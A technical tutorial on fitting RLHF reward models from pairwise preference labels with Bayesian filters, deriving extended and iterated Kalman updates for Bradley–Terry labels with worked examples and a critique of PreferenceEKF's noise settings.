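# Training neural network reward models with Bayesian filters

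## Reward models, preference labels and recursive estimation

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to a piece of behaviour, such as a robot's movement or a chatbot's answer. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so engineers use a reward model when they have no formula for what counts as good. They collect human judgements on a modest number of examples, fit a neural network to those judgements and use the network to score everything else. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

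Most reward models are trained by gradient descent on a fixed set of judgements. A Bayesian filter instead keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights, updates it after each judgement, and can then discard the judgement. The distribution shows which aspects of the reward are still uncertain, so a learner can use it to choose the next question. The main direct evidence that this works for neural networks comes from Zhou and Biyik (2026), *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, which describes a method called PreferenceEKF. Most of the method's components are decades older, and nearly all of them can be understood through problems small enough to solve by hand.

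### From a comparison to a probability

An annotator usually compares two options, a and b, and picks one. The preference label is y = 1 if the annotator picks a and y = 0 otherwise. In Zhou and Biyik's main experiments, the options are 50-step stretches of simulated robot or maze behaviour. The network scores each step, and the sum of the scores for a is its return $R_\theta(a)$, where θ stands for all the network's weights. For a language model, each option would be a whole response with a single score.

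Something has to connect scores to labels, and in most work that is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$p = \frac{e^{\beta R_\theta(a)}}{e^{\beta R_\theta(a)} + e^{\beta R_\theta(b)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta\,[R_\theta(a) - R_\theta(b)]$$

p is the probability that the annotator prefers a, and σ is the logistic function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to both returns doesn't change it. Equal rewards give p = 0.5.

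The parameter β sets how reliably the annotator picks the better option. People call it a temperature, although a higher β means less randomness. With β = 1, an annotator picks the better option 62% of the time when the reward gap is 0.5. With β = 7, which Zhou and Biyik used to generate artificial labels, the same gap gives 97%, while a gap of 0.1 gives only 67%. This setting produced roughly 5 to 15% mistaken labels across their tasks. Labels alone cannot separate β from the scale of the reward, because doubling all rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. In practice, people fix β and let the network learn the scale.

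This model makes the fairly strong assumption that all labels come from one annotator with one stable reward function, whose mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. It does not fit an annotator who clicks the wrong button 5% of the time regardless of the gap. Each yes-or-no label also carries at most one bit of information, which is why RLHF needs so many labels and why choosing the questions well matters.

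### Yesterday's posterior as today's prior

The standard way to fit the weights is maximum likelihood: find the θ that makes the observed labels most probable under Bradley–Terry. That produces a single setting of the weights and no indication of how many other settings would have done nearly as well. A Bayesian keeps all of them, each with a probability. Write $D_{1:i}$ for the first i comparisons with their labels, and $Q_i$ for the i-th pair of options. If the weights stay fixed, Bayes' rule gives

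$$p(\theta \mid D_{1:i}) \;\propto\; p(y_i \mid \theta, Q_i)\; p(\theta \mid D_{1:i-1})$$

The left side is the posterior after i labels. The last factor is the posterior after i − 1 labels, which takes the place of the prior. This works because the full posterior is the original prior times one likelihood factor per label, and the prior times the first i − 1 of those factors is the earlier posterior.

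Suppose the weights have only two possible settings, A and B, each with prior probability 1/2. On the first comparison, A gives the first option a 0.8 chance of winning and B gives it 0.4. The annotator picks the first option, so the probability of A rises to 2/3. On the second comparison, A gives the first option a 0.3 chance and B gives it 0.6, and the annotator again picks the first option. Since 2/3 × 0.3 equals 1/3 × 0.6, A and B are equally likely again. Storing both labels and updating the original prior on them together gives the same result, because 0.8 × 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.6 both equal 0.24.

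The regrouping requires the labels to be independent of each other given the weights. This assumption fails if an annotator answers the tenth question so as to look consistent with the ninth. It still holds if the learner uses the first nine answers to choose the tenth question, because that choice depends only on data already included in the posterior.

The exact posterior is hard to store for a neural network. With two candidate settings, it is a single number. But Zhou and Biyik's standard network has two hidden layers of 64 units, which gives it more than four thousand weights, and the exact posterior over those has no short description. In general, the only way to write it down is to keep the prior and every label, and a filter is meant to avoid storing past labels. A practical filter therefore needs a summary that stays compact after each update. The classic choice is a Gaussian, which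 a mean μ and a covariance Σ describe completely.

### The Kalman filter on one number

In one well-known case the Gaussian summary loses nothing. Say you want the weight of a parcel. Your prior guess is 10 kg with variance 4, and your scale makes Gaussian errors with variance V = 1. The Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, handles each reading y in a few lines:

$$K = \frac{\Sigma}{\Sigma + V}, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(y - \mu), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow (1 - K)\,\Sigma$$

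K is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the surprise y − μ that goes into the new estimate. It is near 1 when the current belief is vague compared with the scale, and near 0 when the belief is already sharp. Three readings of 12, 11 and 12 kg give this:

| Reading (kg) | Gain K | Mean μ | Variance Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (prior) | | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 11.60 | 0.80 |
| 11 | 0.44 | 11.33 | 0.44 |
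| 12 | 0.31 | 11.54 | 0.31 |

Averaging the prior and all three readings in one batch, with each weighted by its precision (one over its variance), also gives a mean of 11.54 and a variance of 0.31. Each reading adds 1/V to the precision, which goes from 0.25 to 1.25, 2.25 and 3.25. One drawback is that the values in the last column don't depend on the readings. If the scale had shown 12, then 30, then 2, the filter would have ended with a poor mean and the same variance.

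Those lines are the *update* step. Before it comes a *predict* step, which allows for the possibility that the quantity has moved since the last reading. For a number that drifts at random, the mean stays put and the variance grows by a fixed amount U, the process noise: Σ ← Σ + U. With U = 0 the gain shrinks towards zero and the estimate freezes. With U = 0.2 in the parcel example the gain levels off near 0.36, so old readings gradually fade. For network weights the same step reads

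$$p(\theta_i \mid D_{1:i-1}) = \int p(\theta_i \mid \theta_{i-1})\; p(\theta_{i-1} \mid D_{1:i-1})\; d\theta_{i-1}$$

and the result takes the place of the old posterior in Bayes' rule.

If U is zero and the prior is extremely vague, the filter reduces to a running average. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) use that connection in *Kalman Filter Enhanced GRPO for Reinforcement Learning-Based Language Model Reasoning* to replace the average reward over a group of sampled answers with a filtered one. Filters of this kind smooth reward values or baselines during reinforcement learning, but they do not estimate the weights of a reward model, which is the task here. The paper's main experiments use a rule that checks the answer instead of a reward model.

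### What labels and networks break

The parcel calculation is exact because the belief is Gaussian and each reading is a linear function of the unknown plus Gaussian noise of known size. Preference labels and neural networks violate these conditions for different reasons.

A preference label y is either 0 or 1, so if the model predicts p = 0.9, the error y − p can only be +0.1 or −0.9. The error's variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here but 0.25 when p = 0.5, so the noise level depends on the weights being estimated. Multiplying a Gaussian prior by a logistic likelihood also gives a skewed posterior, because a label in favour of a multiplies the prior density by nearly 0 at weights that score b much higher than a, and by nearly 1 at weights that score a much higher.

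Even if annotators gave numerical scores with Gaussian errors, the posterior over the network's weights would generally not be Gaussian, because the network's output is a nonlinear function of those weights. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, leaves every score unchanged. So under a prior that treats hidden units alike, the true posterior has many identical peaks, and a single Gaussian can fit only one of them. These peaks make identical predictions, so missing the others is probably a smaller practical problem than the curvature around a single peak.

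The extended Kalman filter (EKF) handles both problems by replacing the curved function from weights to predicted label with its tangent at the current mean and treating the leftover error as Gaussian. It then proceeds as if the problem were linear, so the inference is only approximate. *Training Multilayer Perceptrons with the Extended Kalman Algorithm* (Singhal and Wu, 1989), an early application of the EKF to neural networks, warns that for nonlinear systems the filter is not optimal and that its estimates "can only loosely be termed conditional means".

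The chapter *TrueSkill A solution expectation propagation* describes another repair, used for rating game players. It replaces a non-Gaussian distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance, which then serves as the prior for the next game. With either repair, the Bayesian recursion is sound, but compressing the distribution after each step introduces errors that carry into the next prior.

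### Refitting or passing once

When new labels arrive, the usual practice is to add them to the dataset and train on all of it. Zhou and Biyik's four comparison methods do this after each new label, while PreferenceEKF updates on only the newest one. Real refits make many passes through the data, but even with one pass after each label, a method that retrains on everything would process 1 + 2 + … + 60 = 1,830 labels, counting repeats, over a budget of 60 labels and ignoring a small warm-up set, compared with 60 for PreferenceEKF.

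A plain gradient step on only the newest label can overwrite weights that earlier labels depended on, because it has no record of which weights those are. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and Zhou and Biyik give it as the reason their comparison methods revisit old data. A filter keeps this record in its covariance. The gain is small in directions of weight space that past labels have tightly constrained, so the weights barely move in those directions.

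Refitting, however, can reinterpret old labels in light of new ones. An EKF linearizes the model for label 5 around the mean it had when label 5 arrived, and it cannot redo that step if label 40 shows the mean was far off. Coulom's Whole-History Rating, a system for chess-style ratings, computes the most probable strengths from every game on record instead of updating incrementally. Coulom reported that it predicted better than several incremental systems and needed more computation, though still under a thousandth of a second per added game. Ratings are far easier to estimate than network weights, so this result does not show how much a reward model loses by filtering instead of refitting, but it suggests that refitting should be the default wherever it takes little computation.

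One-pass updating also requires using each observation only once. Running the three parcel readings through the filter a second time reduces the variance from 0.31 to 0.16, although there are no new measurements. Singhal and Wu made up to 2,000 sweeps through their 1,000 training examples. They used the filter as a fast optimiser, and after that many repetitions its covariance should not be treated as a reliable measure of uncertainty. *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making* (2025) uses much the same equations, with randomly drifting weights and a linearised network, to learn in a single pass.

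### Where the pieces came from

Recursive Gaussian estimation from paired comparisons was developed largely for rating game players. Glickman (1999), in *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments*, treated players' abilities as hidden quantities that change over time. Full likelihood fits were too slow to run regularly for tens of thousands of chess players, so Glickman devised a non-iterative approximation, the basis of the Glicko system. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, in *TrueSkill(TM)*, extended the idea to teams and to games with many competitors, again tracking the uncertainty in each skill. Glicko uses the Bradley–Terry model, while TrueSkill uses Thurstone's similar model, which has Gaussian noise instead of the logistic curve. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) puts both, along with the older Elo system, into one filtering framework. Glicko-style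 ratings remain in wide use, according to *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025). In the terms used here, a rating list is a reward model with one weight per player. Δ is a scaled difference between two weights, so only the logistic label requires approximation.

Research on training neural networks with filters began separately. Singhal and Wu made the network's weights the hidden state of an EKF and tested it on two toy classification problems, where it needed fewer sweeps than back-propagation. On one problem, back-propagation never found the desired solution, while the filter found it from 9 of 10 starting points with four hidden units. The filter's storage and computation requirements led other researchers to "decoupled" filters, which need less of both and which *Training neural networks using sequential extended Kalman filtering* reviews. For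 rewards, Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, used a Kalman filter to learn the weights of a linear reward function from a person's corrections to a robot. In 2022, Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy made filtering practical for deeper networks by tracking only a small subspace of the weights. Zhou and Biyik combined the two lines of research, using a Bradley–Terry label as the observation and 200 subspace coordinates as the state. They believe they are the first to train a neural reward model from preferences this way.

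## Writing the update for one preference label

The EKF handles a preference label much as the parcel filter handles a reading from the scale. The prediction is the probability p that the annotator picks option a, and the reading is the label y, which is 0 or 1. Like the parcel filter, the EKF also needs a value V for the size of the errors in the reading. The two common ways to set V for a preference label can lead to very different posteriors.

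### From a label to a new mean and covariance

Start from a mean μ and a covariance Σ that already includes any process noise from the predict step. Running the network on both options with its weights at μ gives the two returns, and from them Δ and p = σ(Δ). Backpropagation then gives the gradient of Δ with respect to the weights:

$$g = \beta\,[\nabla R_\theta(a) - \nabla R_\theta(b)]$$

This vector has one entry per weight, and each entry shows how fast the reward gap changes as that weight changes. If the two options are nearly the same, the two gradients mostly cancel and g is small, so the label provides little information about the weights.

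The filter compares y with p, not with Δ, so it needs the slope of p. The logistic function has slope p(1 − p), and the chain rule gives the Jacobian

$$H = p(1-p)\,g$$

which is a column vector here. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5, 0.09 when p = 0.9 and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. The EKF uses H as the slope of its tangent at μ, and the rest is the ordinary Kalman update:

$$S = H^\top \Sigma H + V, \qquad K = \frac{\Sigma H}{S}$$

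$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K\,(y - p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - S\,K K^\top$$

S is the innovation variance, the variance the filter predicts for the error y − p. Its first term comes from uncertainty about the weights, and V comes from the annotator's randomness. S is a single number, so the update divides by it instead of inverting a matrix. Σ takes the most memory and computation because it has a row and a column for every weight, so PreferenceEKF tracks a small set of subspace coordinates instead.

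The gain K points along ΣH, which is generally a different direction from g. Suppose two weights affect Δ equally, but the filter has variance 1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The label then moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second, whereas a plain gradient step would move both by the same amount. The update also gives the two weights a slightly negative covariance, because the label gives information only about their sum. If the first weight is lower than its new estimate, the second is probably higher than its own.

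### One label by hand

Suppose a reward model has a single weight θ and Δ = θ, so g = 1. The prior is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, so the model predicts p = 0.5, and H = 0.25. The annotator picks option a, so y = 1 and the error is 0.5.

One natural choice for V is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, which is p(1 − p), or 0.25 here. We call this Bernoulli noise. Then S = 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125 and K = 0.25/0.3125 = 0.8. The new mean is 0.40 and the new variance is 0.80.

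Zhou and Biyik instead use a constant V = 0.07 for every label. This gives S = 0.1325 and K = 1.89, so the mean rises to 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53.

With one weight, we can use numerical integration to check which is closer to the exact posterior. That posterior is the prior density times σ(θ), rescaled to integrate to one, and it has mean 0.413 and variance 0.829. Bernoulli noise gives a mean and variance close to these, while the constant gives a mean more than twice the exact one.

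No single comparison could justify moving the mean as far as 0.94 in this example. If the annotator never erred, the label would reveal the sign of θ with certainty, and the posterior would be the positive half of the bell curve, whose mean is 0.80. A label from a fallible annotator must move the mean less than that.

### The same update in precision form

It is easier to see what V does after rewriting the update in terms of precision, the inverse of the covariance. A standard matrix identity turns the equations above into

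$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \frac{H H^\top}{V}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \Sigma_{\text{new}}\,\frac{H\,(y-p)}{V}$$

With V = p(1 − p), one factor of p(1 − p) cancels:

$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + p(1-p)\,g g^\top, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \Sigma_{\text{new}}\,(y-p)\,g$$

Reward models are usually trained with the logistic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label it received. As a function of Δ, this loss has slope p − y and curvature p(1 − p). So the filter adds the curvature of the newest label's loss to a running total, then takes a gradient descent step on that loss, scaled by the inverse of the total.

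For a neural network, the full curvature has another term, (p − y) times the second derivative of Δ with respect to the weights. The EKF drops this term. If annotators choose option a with probability p, then p − y averages to zero, and so does the term. When the network predicts badly, the average isn't zero, and dropping the term makes the EKF somewhat less accurate.

With a constant V nothing cancels:

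$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \frac{[p(1-p)]^2}{V}\,g g^\top, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \Sigma_{\text{new}}\,\frac{p(1-p)}{V}\,(y-p)\,g$$

In both versions, a label adds precision along the direction g and leaves the precision in every perpendicular direction unchanged. The versions differ only in how much weight they give the label.

### The link to natural gradient descent

Ollivier (2017), in *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter*, proves that the Bernoulli version is the same algorithm as online natural gradient descent. The steps of ordinary gradient descent depend on how the network is parameterised, so measuring one weight in different units changes them. Natural gradient descent removes this dependence by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in each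 direction in weight space. For one preference label, the Fisher matrix is p(1 − p)gg^⊤, which is also the precision that the label adds.

Ollivier's theorem covers any observation whose noise comes from an exponential family, including Gaussian readings and yes-or-no labels. In the theorem, V is the variance that the model predicts for the observation. If the weights do not drift, the filter after t labels has the same weights as natural gradient descent with learning rate 1/(t + 1). Its precision is then t + 1 times the running average of the Fisher matrices, with the prior precision as the starting value. The two methods agree at every step if the gradient method updates its Fisher matrix before it updates the weights.

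Under this equivalence, the filter's accumulated precision sets its learning rate, so nobody has to choose one. Ollivier notes that the resulting rate of 1/(t + 1) is far from optimal when the starting weights are far from good ones. Process noise keeps the rate higher. A follow-up, *The Extended Kalman Filter is a Natural Gradient Descent in Trajectory Space* (2019), extends the equivalence to hidden states that evolve under their own dynamics.

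A filter with constant V is also a natural gradient method, but its loss is the squared error (y − p)²/2V, which corresponds to a Gaussian error with fixed variance V. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025) recounts a matching general derivation, in which the EKF is a single Newton step on a cumulative squared error. Squared error is a legitimate training loss because its expected value, like that of the logistic loss, is lowest at the true probability. So if the Bradley–Terry model holds and labels are plentiful, both versions should converge to much the same reward. With a budget of 60 labels, however, the weight of each label and the filter's uncertainty estimate matter a great deal.

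### How a constant V weights the labels

The ratio of the two versions is p(1 − p)/V. With V = 0.07, the ratio is 3.6 at p = 0.5, so the filter counts one label on an evenly balanced comparison as about 3.6 labels. The ratio falls to 1 at p ≈ 0.92 (or 0.08) and approaches zero as p approaches 1 (or 0).

Zhou and Biyik describe the resulting behaviour in their appendix. When the model is unsure which option wins, H is large and the update is strong, and when the model is confident the gain tends to zero. They present this as a consequence of the logistic slope, but it depends on V being constant. With Bernoulli noise the gain simplifies to

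$$K = \frac{\Sigma g}{1 + p(1-p)\,g^\top \Sigma g}$$

and this rises towards Σg as the model becomes more confident. If the label agrees with a confident prediction, the error y − p is tiny and the weights hardly move. If the label contradicts it, the error is nearly 1 and they move a lot, which seems right for a surprise.

A constant V shrinks the update in that second case. Suppose the one-weight model has a prior mean of −4.6 with variance 1, so that it predicts only a 1% chance for option a, and the annotator picks a anyway. The exact posterior mean is 0.96 higher than the prior mean. The update with Bernoulli noise raises the mean by 0.98, and the update with V = 0.07 raises it by 0.14. With a constant V, a reward model that has become confidently wrong in some region will therefore need many contradicting labels to recover.

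A decent argument for shrinking the update after a surprising label is that annotators sometimes press the wrong button. Zhou and Biyik appeal to such errors when they explain that V = 0.07 "roughly perturbs" the predicted preference with probability 0.07. Taken literally, this confuses a variance with a probability. A variance of 0.07 means a typical error of 0.26 on the probability scale. The numbers happen to be close because an event with probability 0.07 has variance 0.07 × 0.93 = 0.065, but that is the variance of a label the model already predicts with 93% confidence. For an evenly balanced comparison the variance is 0.25, and adding random flips can't reduce it.

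To see how far the reading holds, put the flips into the model explicitly. If an annotator reports the opposite of the intended answer 7% of the time, the probability of seeing y = 1 becomes

$$\tilde p = 0.07 + 0.86\,p$$

The table compares the pull of one label under the three treatments. The pull is the number that multiplies Σ_new g in the mean update. The first column is the reward model's probability, before any flips, for the answer the annotator then reported.

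| Predicted probability of the reported answer | Bernoulli noise | V = 0.07 | Bernoulli noise with 7% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.43 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.11 |

In the bottom row, where the label strongly contradicts the prediction, the constant behaves much like a 7% error rate. Such a label is probably a mistake, and both treatments discount it. The interpretation fails at p = 0.5, where the model is least certain. Allowing for flipped labels should make the update there slightly smaller than under plain Bernoulli noise, but V = 0.07 makes it about four times as large as under the flip model.

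The straightforward way to allow for wrong clicks is to replace p with p̃, using H = 0.86p(1 − p)g and V = p̃(1 − p̃). This takes no extra computation. In the first example, where the model predicted 0.5, it gives a mean of 0.36 and a variance of 0.84.

Zhou and Biyik chose V by tuning, and their filter performed well with the value they found, however V is interpreted. Ollivier derives the alternative but doesn't test it in practice. Comparing the two noise models on the same preference data would take little work and would be more informative than further argument about which is more principled.

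### One label coded as two numbers

PreferenceEKF's appendix raises another question about V because it describes the label as having two components, one for each option. In this coding, a vote for option a is (1, 0), the prediction is (p, 1 − p), and V is the two-by-two matrix 0.07·I, which gives each component independent noise.

But the second component is just one minus the first. Its error is −(y − p) and its Jacobian is −H, so it contributes −H × −(y − p) = H(y − p) to the mean and another HH^⊤ to the precision. Independent noise makes the filter treat this duplicate as fresh evidence:

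$$\Sigma_{\text{new}}^{-1} = \Sigma^{-1} + \frac{2\,H H^\top}{0.07}$$

The label counts twice, exactly as if V were 0.035. In the one-weight example the mean goes to 1.28 and the variance to 0.36.

The true noise in the two components is perfectly negatively correlated, so its covariance matrix has no inverse. Ollivier avoids this by leaving out the last class, whose probability the others determine. For a two-way comparison, this means going back to a single number y.

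The appendix describes a Jacobian with two rows but then derives an explicit formula with only one, so it is unclear which coding the experiments used. If they used two components, the tuned value of V would already account for the doubling, and copying that value, 0.07, into a one-component filter would give weaker updates than PreferenceEKF's.

### Re-linearising around a better point

Even with the right noise, the tangent at the old mean may be a poor guide if the label moves the weights a long way. The *iterated* EKF takes the tangent again at the new estimate and repeats the update. This is easiest to understand as optimisation, which is how nmayorov, in *ekf update optimization*, derives it. The best estimate after one label minimises the sum of two penalties, one for leaving the prior and one for missing the label:

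$$\tfrac12\,(\theta-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\theta-\mu) \;+\; \frac{(y - p(\theta))^2}{2V}$$

The Gauss–Newton method solves problems of this kind by replacing p(θ) with its tangent at the current guess, solving the resulting quadratic problem exactly, and starting again from the solution. Starting from θ₀ = μ, each round computes

$$\theta_{k+1} = \mu + K_k\,\big[\,y - p_k - H_k^\top(\mu - \theta_k)\,\big]$$

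where p_k, H_k and K_k come from the network at θ_k. The first round is the ordinary EKF update. In every round μ and Σ remain the original prior, and only the place where the tangent touches the curve changes. The covariance update happens once, at the end.

For the one-weight example with V = 0.07, five rounds give estimates of 0.943, 0.857, 0.877, 0.873 and 0.874, with a final variance of 0.62. The estimates converge to about twice the exact mean of 0.413 because iterating improves the tangent but doesn't change the noise model. With Bernoulli noise, recomputed in each round, the estimate settles by the second round at 0.401, the peak of the exact posterior, with variance 0.81. The exact mean is slightly higher than the peak because the posterior is skewed.

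Zhou and Biyik use an iterated EKF with five re-linearisations per label. They found that iteration improved the fit to held-out preferences and slightly increased running time, and that the method was fairly robust to the exact number of re-linearisations.

They also name Dynamax as the software library that does their filtering, but the routine that probml publishes for it differs from the method above. Each pass of its loop uses the mean and covariance from the previous pass as the prior, so five passes condition on the same label five times. In the example of the parcel on the scale, there is no curve to re-linearise, so extra passes should change nothing. One reading of 12 kg should give a mean of 11.60 and a variance of 0.80, however many passes are run. Five passes of the loop instead give 11.90 and 0.19, which is the correct result for five separate readings of 12 kg.

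The table below shows how each variant updates on the single label in the one-weight example. The last column is the increase in precision. The Fisher information in one yes-or-no label can't exceed 0.25 in this example.

| Update | Mean | Variance | Precision added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| Bernoulli noise, one pass | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| V = 0.07, one pass | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
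| V = 0.07, two components, one pass | 1.28 | 0.36 | 1.79 |
| V = 0.07, five Gauss–Newton rounds | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| V = 0.07, five passes of the Dynamax loop | 1.68 | 0.28 | 2.51 |
| V = 0.07, two components, five passes of the loop | 1.95 | 0.20 | 4.04 |

In the last row, one label counts as much as at least sixteen labels would. This multiple depends on the prior and on g, so it does not transfer directly to PreferenceEKF, whose prior variance is 0.07 per coordinate. When each pass barely changes p, five passes add close to five times as much precision as one pass.

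Whether PreferenceEKF's results involve this repeated counting depends on how its code calls the routine. The paper names the library and describes five re-linearisations, which fits the routine's option for repeated passes. But if every pass counted the label again, going from one pass to five would act roughly like dividing V by up to five. That is hard to reconcile with Zhou and Biyik's report that performance was sensitive to V but robust to the number of re-linearisations, unless they varied that number only a little. Anyone who builds on the method should run the parcel test first.

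### Alternatives to the tangent

Moment matching, the repair that TrueSkill uses for game ratings, replaces the exact posterior with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. In the one-weight example it returns 0.413 and 0.829 by definition. For a network, the exact calculation over all the weights is out of reach, but a useful shortcut applies, because the label depends on the weights only through Δ. Take the tangent of Δ instead of the tangent of p. The belief about Δ is then a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean m = Δ(μ) and variance s² = g^⊤Σg. Multiply it by the logistic curve, find the new mean m′ and variance s′² by numerical integration, and pass the change back to the weights:

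$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + \frac{m' - m}{s^2}\,\Sigma g, \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - \frac{s^2 - s'^2}{s^4}\,\Sigma g\,g^\top \Sigma$$

The integral is one-dimensional regardless of the network's size, so it adds almost nothing to the running time. The update also doesn't require choosing V, because the logistic curve already describes the annotator's randomness.

For the mean, moment matching changes three numbers in the EKF. The error y − p becomes y − P, where P is the predicted probability averaged over the whole belief about Δ. The slope p(1 − p) at the centre of the belief becomes the average slope, and the innovation variance becomes P(1 − P). In the example the belief is centred on zero, so P and p are both 0.5 and the error stays the same. The average slope is 0.207 instead of 0.25, and P(1 − P) is 0.25. The gain is 0.83, which gives the exact mean. Moment matching cannot correct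 for the network's curvature, because g is still a tangent taken at μ.

Sigma-point filters also address that curvature. *Iterated Filters for Nonlinear Transition Models* (2023) contrasts them with the EKF's analytical linearisation and gives the unscented and cubature Kalman filters as examples. They run the model at deliberately spaced weight settings and estimate the averages from the results instead of differentiating. The cubature version needs two settings for each tracked coordinate, so PreferenceEKF's 200 coordinates would require running 400 versions of the network for every label. That is feasible for a small reward model. These filters still need a sensible V and still produce a single Gaussian.

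A particle filter represents the posterior with a collection of complete weight settings instead of a Gaussian. It multiplies the importance of each setting by the probability that setting gave to the new label, and occasionally replaces the unimportant settings with copies of the important ones. The calculation with two candidate settings, A and B, was a particle filter with two particles. Zhou and Biyik suggest this approach for annotators who disagree, whose labels may give the posterior several separate peaks, though they expect it to be less efficient. The difficulty grows quickly with the number of coordinates. In 200 dimensions, a random collection of settings will rarely contain one that fits many labels well. After a few dozen labels, a few particles therefore tend to hold nearly all the importance, and the spread among them greatly understates the real uncertainty.

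## Setting the noise levels and following the posterior

The update for one label requires us to choose the prior covariance W, the process noise U and the measurement noise V. Their effects build up over a sequence of labels, so we first follow a belief through several updates with a simple prior, no process noise and Bernoulli measurement noise.

### Three labels on two weights

Suppose the reward for a robot arm has two weights, θ₁ for speed and θ₂ for grip force. Δ is the difference in speed times θ₁ plus the difference in grip force times θ₂, so the gradient g is the pair of differences. Both weights start with mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.

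In the first comparison, option a is one unit faster and grips equally hard, so g = (1, 0). The annotator picks a, and the update is the same as in the earlier one-weight example. The estimate of θ₁ moves to 0.40 with variance 0.80, and the estimate of θ₂ does not change.

In the second comparison, option a is one unit faster and grips one unit harder, so g = (1, 1). The model now has Δ = 0.40 and predicts p = 0.60, but the annotator picks b, which makes the error −0.60. Dividing Σg = (0.80, 1) by 1 + 0.24 × 1.80 = 1.43 gives the gain, (0.56, 0.70). Both means fall, and the mean for grip force falls further because its variance was larger.

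The third label is for the same comparison as the second, and the annotator picks b again. The model predicted p = 0.41 this time, so the error is only −0.41.

| After | Mean of θ₁ | Mean of θ₂ | Variance of θ₁ | Variance of θ₂ | Covariance | Variance of θ₁ + θ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Label 1: g = (1, 0), y = 1 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1.80 |
| Label 2: g = (1, 1), y = 0 | 0.07 | −0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | −0.13 | 1.26 |
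| Label 3: g = (1, 1), y = 0 | −0.11 | −0.64 | 0.63 | 0.74 | −0.21 | 0.96 |

The second and third labels both concern the sum θ₁ + θ₂. Each adds about 0.24 to the sum's precision, but the variance falls by 0.54 the first time and by 0.29 the second, because the same increase in precision reduces the variance less when the precision is already higher. The second reduction assumes that the annotator judged the pair afresh. If the annotator simply remembered the previous answer, the third label provides no new evidence, but the filter cannot detect this.

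Labels 2 and 3 provide almost no information about the difference θ₁ − θ₂, whose variance is 1.80 after the first label and 1.79 after the third. In a larger model, the same is true of most directions. PreferenceEKF starts with variance 0.07 in each of its 200 coordinates and adds 0.0001 to each before every label. If each label updates the covariance once, 60 labels can reduce the variance in at most 60 directions, so at least 140 directions finish with variance 0.076, slightly more than they started with.

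Suppose the options in a fourth comparison differ only in speed, and the annotator picks the faster one. The estimate for θ₁ rises and, because of the negative covariance, the estimate for θ₂ falls by about a third as much, even though the options didn't differ in grip force. If speed is better than previously estimated, then grip force must be worse to explain why the annotator twice rejected the fast, hard-gripping option. A filter that stored only the variances would leave the estimate for θ₂ unchanged.

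### The order of the labels

Exact Bayesian updating with fixed weights gives the same posterior whatever order the labels arrive in. The EKF's posterior depends slightly on the order, because the filter takes each tangent at the current mean. In the example, swapping the first two labels changes the mean negligibly, from (0.066, −0.418) to (0.070, −0.414). With V = 0.07 in place of Bernoulli noise, the two orders give (0.32, −1.09) and (0.36, −1.10). The gap in θ₁ is about nine times larger because the steps are larger, so the second tangent depends more on which label came first.

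Both results come from a reward that is linear in its weights, where the logistic curve is the only nonlinearity. A neural network also multiplies weights in one layer by weights in the next. In a minimal example, one comparison has Δ = θ₁, another has Δ = θ₁θ₂, and the annotator picks option a both times. At the prior mean of (0, 0), the product has zero gradient. If the filter processes the product comparison first, that answer has no effect and the filter ends at (0.40, 0). If it processes the product comparison second, θ₁ has already moved to 0.40, so the gradient is no longer zero and the filter ends at (0.40, 0.19). An exact posterior would retain the evidence from the product comparison that the two weights probably share a sign.

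Anyone who has kept the labels can therefore easily test for approximation error by setting U to zero, replaying the labels in several random orders, and comparing the final predictions on new pairs. Any disagreement is approximation error. The test also works when the learner chose the questions adaptively.

### How long the filter remembers

So far U has been zero. With process noise, the variance levels off in directions that new labels keep providing information about, as the gain did in the parcel example.

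Consider one such direction, where every label adds the same precision i. Let P be the variance just after an update. The predict step raises it to P + U, and the next label adds i to the precision. At the steady state this returns the variance to P:

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P+U} + i$$

Multiplying out gives P² + UP − U/i = 0, whose positive root is

$$P = \frac{-U + \sqrt{U^2 + 4U/i}}{2}$$

PreferenceEKF uses U = 0.0001. For a gradient of length 1 and an evenly balanced comparison, Bernoulli noise gives i = 0.25, and P is about 0.02. Each new label multiplies the influence of older ones by P/(P + U), which is 0.995, so the filter has a memory of roughly 200 labels.

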